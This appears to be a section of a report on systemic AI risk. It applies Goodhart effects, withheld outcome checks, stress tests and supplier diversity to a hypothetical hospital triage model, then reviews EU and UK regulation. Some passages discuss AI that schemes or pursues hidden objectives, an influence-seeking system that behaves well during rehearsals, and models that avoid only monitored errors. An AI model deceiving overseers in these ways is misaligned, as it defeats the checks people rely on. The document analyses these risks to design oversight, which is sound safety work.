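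If the supplier trains the model on both measures, they become a single, broader proxy, and anything they leave out can still get worse. Some checks therefore have to stay out of training. Each month, senior doctors could review the records of 400 patients who turned out to be urgently ill and count how many the model had marked as able to wait. If the true rate were still 10%, chance would rarely push the result above 13%, so a result of 15% would suggest that the rate had risen. The experiments by Gao and colleagues support this kind of check, since they could tell when quality began to fall only by using a separate gold model.

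A check becomes less reliable when the group also uses it to choose between versions. Suppose the supplier builds 50 equally good versions that each miss 10% of urgently ill patients. The group tests each version on a different set of 400 such patients and picks the one with the best result. That version will typically appear to miss only about 6.6% by luck, an effect called regressional Goodhart. The group would need to test the chosen version on new patients to find its real error rate.

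Updating the objective during use lets the group correct errors that nobody foresaw. If a patient with a low-urgency score collapses in the waiting room, the supplier can add the case to the training data. Marklund and colleagues expected this to help, though they offered no proof. But in a hospital, the new data can be misleading, because treatment changes the outcome. The computer scientist Rich Caruana has described a model, trained on hospital records, which learned that asthma lowered the risk of dying from pneumonia. Patients with asthma had survived more often because they received more intensive care.

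Someone also needs the power to stop a release without first proving that it is harmful. OpenAI released the flattering version of ChatGPT despite its testers' doubts. Suppose nine in ten updates to the triage model would each prevent two missed patients a day, and the tenth would cause ten more. Experienced nurses feel uneasy about 80% of the bad updates and 10% of the good ones. When they feel uneasy, the update still has a 53% chance of being good, but releasing it would add about 3.6 missed patients a day on average, so the group should stop it.

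Asking nurses to approve each score is a weaker safeguard. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) warn in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* that people who review AI recommendations may stop using their own judgement and rubber-stamp them. Each hospital in the group would have only one or two missed patients among 200 scores a day, so a nurse could easily get used to agreeing.

### Coping when many hospitals lose the model

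In a stress test, many institutions work out how each would respond to the same imaginary shock. This can reveal plans that would work on their own but fail when carried out together.

If the triage model stops, nurses can score patients by hand, but at first they get through only 70% of the usual number. Each hospital that loses the model then has 60 patients a day to send elsewhere, and each of the others can take 20 extra. If the model fails in one hospital, the other 19 have room for 380 patients, far more than the 60 who need places. If it fails in five, the other 15 have just enough room for the 300 who need places. If it fails in six, 360 patients need places and there are only 280. Each hospital's plan to send patients to its neighbours would pass a test in which only that hospital lost the model, but none of the plans would work if all twenty lost it.

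The Flash Crash gives some support for testing institutions together, since the market failed even though every program may have worked as its owner intended. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, argue that AI agents can likewise be safe individually but unsafe as a group. They recommend testing in stages that gradually increase the possible harm. But a stress test covers only the shocks its designers think of. For example, a test of Ross and colleagues' simulated market that used only honest information would have been reassuring.

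An audit of model similarity checks whether two models fail on the same cases. The group could run two triage models on the records of 1,000 urgently ill patients. If each model misses 100 patients and their errors are independent, they will have about 10 misses in common. If they have 60 in common, the second model would catch only 40 of the 100 patients the first one missed. Researchers have compared hundreds of models in similar ways, but mostly on exam questions, and the results may not carry over to emergencies.

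An audit can also overlook shared components that have not yet failed. Reed and colleagues explain that the companies that build, adapt and supply an AI product may not pass on what they know about its risks, often for commercial reasons. A hospital might never learn that two suppliers use the same underlying model or cloud service.

Using separate suppliers limits how many hospitals a single fault can reach, just as Mac and Linux computers escaped the CrowdStrike outage. With two suppliers, one failure would still affect ten of the twenty hospitals, more than the group can absorb. With four, it would affect only five, and the others could help. If each supplier's model fails for one day every ten years, the hospitals together lose the same number of days however many suppliers there are, but having four suppliers spreads those losses over four different days instead of hitting all twenty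 hospitals at once.

Practice at manual triage could protect the group as much as adding suppliers. If nurses learned to handle 90% of the usual number of patients by hand, the group could absorb ten failures instead of five, so two suppliers would be enough. Nurses used paper during the CrowdStrike outage, which suggests that such skills are useful.

Rehearsing a recovery can reveal missing steps. A realistic rehearsal would probably have shown some of CrowdStrike's customers that their recovery keys were on servers that could crash too. If all twenty hospitals lost the triage model before nurses had practised working without it, the group would fall behind by 50 patients an hour. Shortening the recovery from ten hours to two would cut the number of people left waiting from 500 to 100.

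These measures would not remove a shared motive to misbehave, and an influence-seeking system could behave well in every rehearsal. But Christiano suggested that such systems would misbehave only when people seem unlikely to recover. If so, manual skills and working backups would also give them less reason to misbehave.

### What the measures would cost

| Measure | Effect on bad triage scores | Effect on simultaneous failure | Main cost to the hospital group |
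|---|---|---|---|
| Several independent measures | Can reveal a trick that improves only one measure | Little | Collecting more data and deciding what to do when measures disagree |
| Outcome checks withheld from training | Reveal the rise in missed patients | Can reveal a fault shared by all hospitals, but only after it causes errors | About 100 hours of doctors' time for 400 records, at 15 minutes each |
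| Updating the objective | Corrects errors that people have found | Can increase the risk if every hospital receives a faulty update | Retraining and retesting |
| Power to stop a release | Keeps out some bad versions | Keeps out some shared faults | Delays to good updates |
| Stress test across the group | Little | Reveals plans that rely on the same spare capacity | Staff time in all twenty hospitals |
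| Similarity audit | Helps the group choose a useful second model | Estimates how often two models would fail together | Reliable patient records and access to the suppliers' models |
| Separate suppliers | Help if one model checks another | Limit how far one fault spreads | More contracts and training, and less data for each supplier |
| Manual triage practice | Provides scores that don't depend on the model | Raises the number of failures the group can absorb from five to ten | With one eight-hour shift a month in each hospital, about 4,800 delayed patients a year at first, falling to 1,600 |
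| Rehearsed recovery | Little | Shortens an outage | Staff time and planned interruptions |

Unlike most safeguards, manual practice helps substantially with both problems. Nurses who score patients without seeing the model's answers keep their skills, and the group can compare their scores with the model's. The comparison would be weaker if the nurses had learned triage mainly by watching the model.

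Staged release would also help with faults that appear quickly. The group could try each update in one hospital before sending it to the other nineteen, though this would delay improvements elsewhere.

### Where the safeguards conflict

A common standard makes errors easier to detect. Together, the hospitals see 200 urgently ill patients a day, so they can collect the 400 records for a review in two days, while a single hospital would need 40 days. But a flaw in the standard would mislead every hospital. If the group counted only deaths in hospital, for example, it would overlook patients who went home with a low-urgency score and died there. To help catch such flaws, the hospitals could pool their records but have a few of their doctors judge outcomes in a different way.

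Buying a second model raises a similar difficulty, because more capable models tend to share more of their errors. Suppose the group has two models score every patient and treats anyone as urgent if either score is urgent. The first model misses 10% of urgently ill patients. The most accurate alternative also misses 10%, including 60% of those the first misses, so both miss 6%. A weaker model misses 15%, but only 20% of those the first misses, so both miss just 2%. The weaker model is the better checker, as long as it doesn't raise too many false alarms. It would be a worse choice than either of the others as the only model in ten hospitals, because it would miss five more urgently ill patients a day.

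Doctors' time is expensive, so the group might ask an AI model to review the records instead. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) examines a more dangerous version of this arrangement, in which AI agents do much of the research meant to establish that the next generation of AI is safe. The paper argues that the conclusion could be disastrously wrong even if no agent is trying to sabotage the work. Training favours research that human reviewers approve, so the errors that remain tend to be those that reviewers miss. Agents with similar training may also make the same errors.

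In their example, ten papers each give evidence that a new model isn't scheming, or pursuing a hidden objective. Suppose that before reading the papers, we think there is a 20% chance that the model is scheming. Each paper would certainly be favourable if the model were safe, and would be favourable half the time if it were scheming. If the papers are independent, ten favourable ones reduce the chance of scheming to about 0.02%. Now suppose they all depend on one assumption that has a 10% chance of being false, and that if it is false, they would all be favourable whether or not the model is scheming. The chance of scheming is then about 2.5%, a hundred times higher. Another hundred favourable papers based on the same assumption would barely reduce it.

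Reading only a few important papers would make the shared assumptions easier to find. But if an AI agent chose the papers, people would have to trust its choice. Bowkis and colleagues make a theoretical argument and acknowledge that many errors in current AI research are fairly easy to catch. They propose an experiment in which one team hides errors in a collection of papers and another team uses AI to look for them.

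The hospital group could test an AI reviewer the same way, by adding records with known mistakes. The group should also hide the triage model's scores until the reviewer has given its own. Reid and colleagues warn that agents can reinforce one another's errors when they should be judging independently.

Successful repairs can also hide the need for a larger change. If nurses correct 25 of the 30 missed patients each day, the hospitals' results will look good, and managers may decide they need fewer nurses. Christiano had the same worry about society as a whole.

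Nobody should leave patients in danger to preserve a warning. The group could instead record the model's errors before nurses correct them, and agree in advance to withdraw the model if it misses more than, say, 12% of urgently ill patients. This would work for ordinary mistakes, but might not for a system that had learned to avoid only the errors people record.

### The EU's systemic-risk duties

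The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk". They must test these models, including by trying to provoke harmful behaviour, and reduce the risks to society. They must also report serious incidents and protect the models from cyberattacks. The duties took effect in August 2025, and the European Commission was due to gain the power to enforce them a year later.

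Hacker and colleagues criticise how the Act decides which models to cover. The Act presumes that a model is capable enough to be covered if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations, and it ties systemic risk to the abilities of the most advanced models, whereas research on financial crises emphasises how institutions interact. The Act's systemic-risk duties could therefore miss a small triage model used in every hospital in a country but cover a much larger model that few people depended on.

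Hacker and colleagues think the EU's Digital Services Act identifies systemic risk better. Its strictest rules apply to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, a threshold which reflects how many people a failure could reach. However, that threshold was not designed for hospital software either.

The AI Act's duties therefore guard better against the wrong-measures pathway than against simultaneous failure. A developer's tests might reveal that a model flatters users or cheats, but testing one model at a time can't show whether several would make the same mistake on the same day. Reed and colleagues add that developers know their models' weaknesses but not how customers will use the models, while customers often have the opposite problem. The Act's separate rules for high-risk uses, including emergency triage, do not yet apply.

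### Britain's plans for AI stress tests

Britain's House of Commons Treasury Committee published *Artificial intelligence in financial services* (2026) on 20 January. According to Reuters' *Britain needs 'AI stress tests' for financial services, lawmakers say* (2026), the committee criticised a "wait and see" approach and told the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) to start AI-specific stress tests, which would prepare firms for market shocks caused by automated systems.

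The committee also wanted the FCA to explain, by the end of 2026, how consumer protection rules apply to AI and how well senior managers must understand the systems they oversee. By the same deadline, it wanted the Treasury to designate major AI and cloud providers as "critical third parties", which would let regulators supervise the risks that those providers' failure could pose to the financial system.

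Sarah Breeden (2026), the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, rejected the "wait and see" criticism in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* but agreed that stress tests were valuable. She wrote on 1 April that the Bank was studying AI scenarios and working to include them in cyber and operational tests. It was also developing simulations with other countries' authorities to learn when AI trading agents might all react alike and make a crisis worse. She said financial firms were not yet using advanced AI in ways that threatened the whole system, but the risk could grow quickly. The Treasury had not yet designated any critical third parties.

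The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (26 November 2026) says recent incidents illustrate how hard it is to control AI agents, both individually and in groups. It also warns that shared technologies and providers are tying financial institutions more closely together. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports that the Bank's Financial Policy Committee examined what could happen when many agents respond to similar information.

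According to Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026), the Bank will include a scenario about the most capable AI models in its 2027 test of how financial firms cope with cyberattacks and disrupted services. In a survey by the Bank and the FCA, 88% of responding firms expected these models' cyber abilities to have a moderate or high impact on their risks within two years. A financial industry group had simulated the disruption of a global cloud provider in October, and financial authorities planned to rehearse their response to several simultaneous AI incidents in December.

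The Bank of England's *Cyber and Operational Resilience Stress Test (CORST)* describes a test running throughout 2026, with findings due in summer 2027. The test's scenario involves disruption to cloud and other outside providers, and it is unclear how the new AI scenario fits with this one.

These exercises mainly concern attacks and interrupted services, so they are less suited to finding out whether trading agents would all make the same bad decision while every computer was working. A system-wide test of markets could examine that. Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026) reported in October that AI was one option for the next such exercise, but the Bank had not decided. The current exercise includes a fall in the value of AI companies, which would test investors' exposure to the industry but not the behaviour of AI systems.

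Formal rules may take longer. According to NDTV Profit's *AI Debt, Iran Conflict Can Deepen Financial Market Risks, BoE Warns*, Bank of England governor Andrew Bailey wants rigorous testing of the most advanced models before and after release. He thinks regulators should first understand how these models behave and find credible points to intervene.
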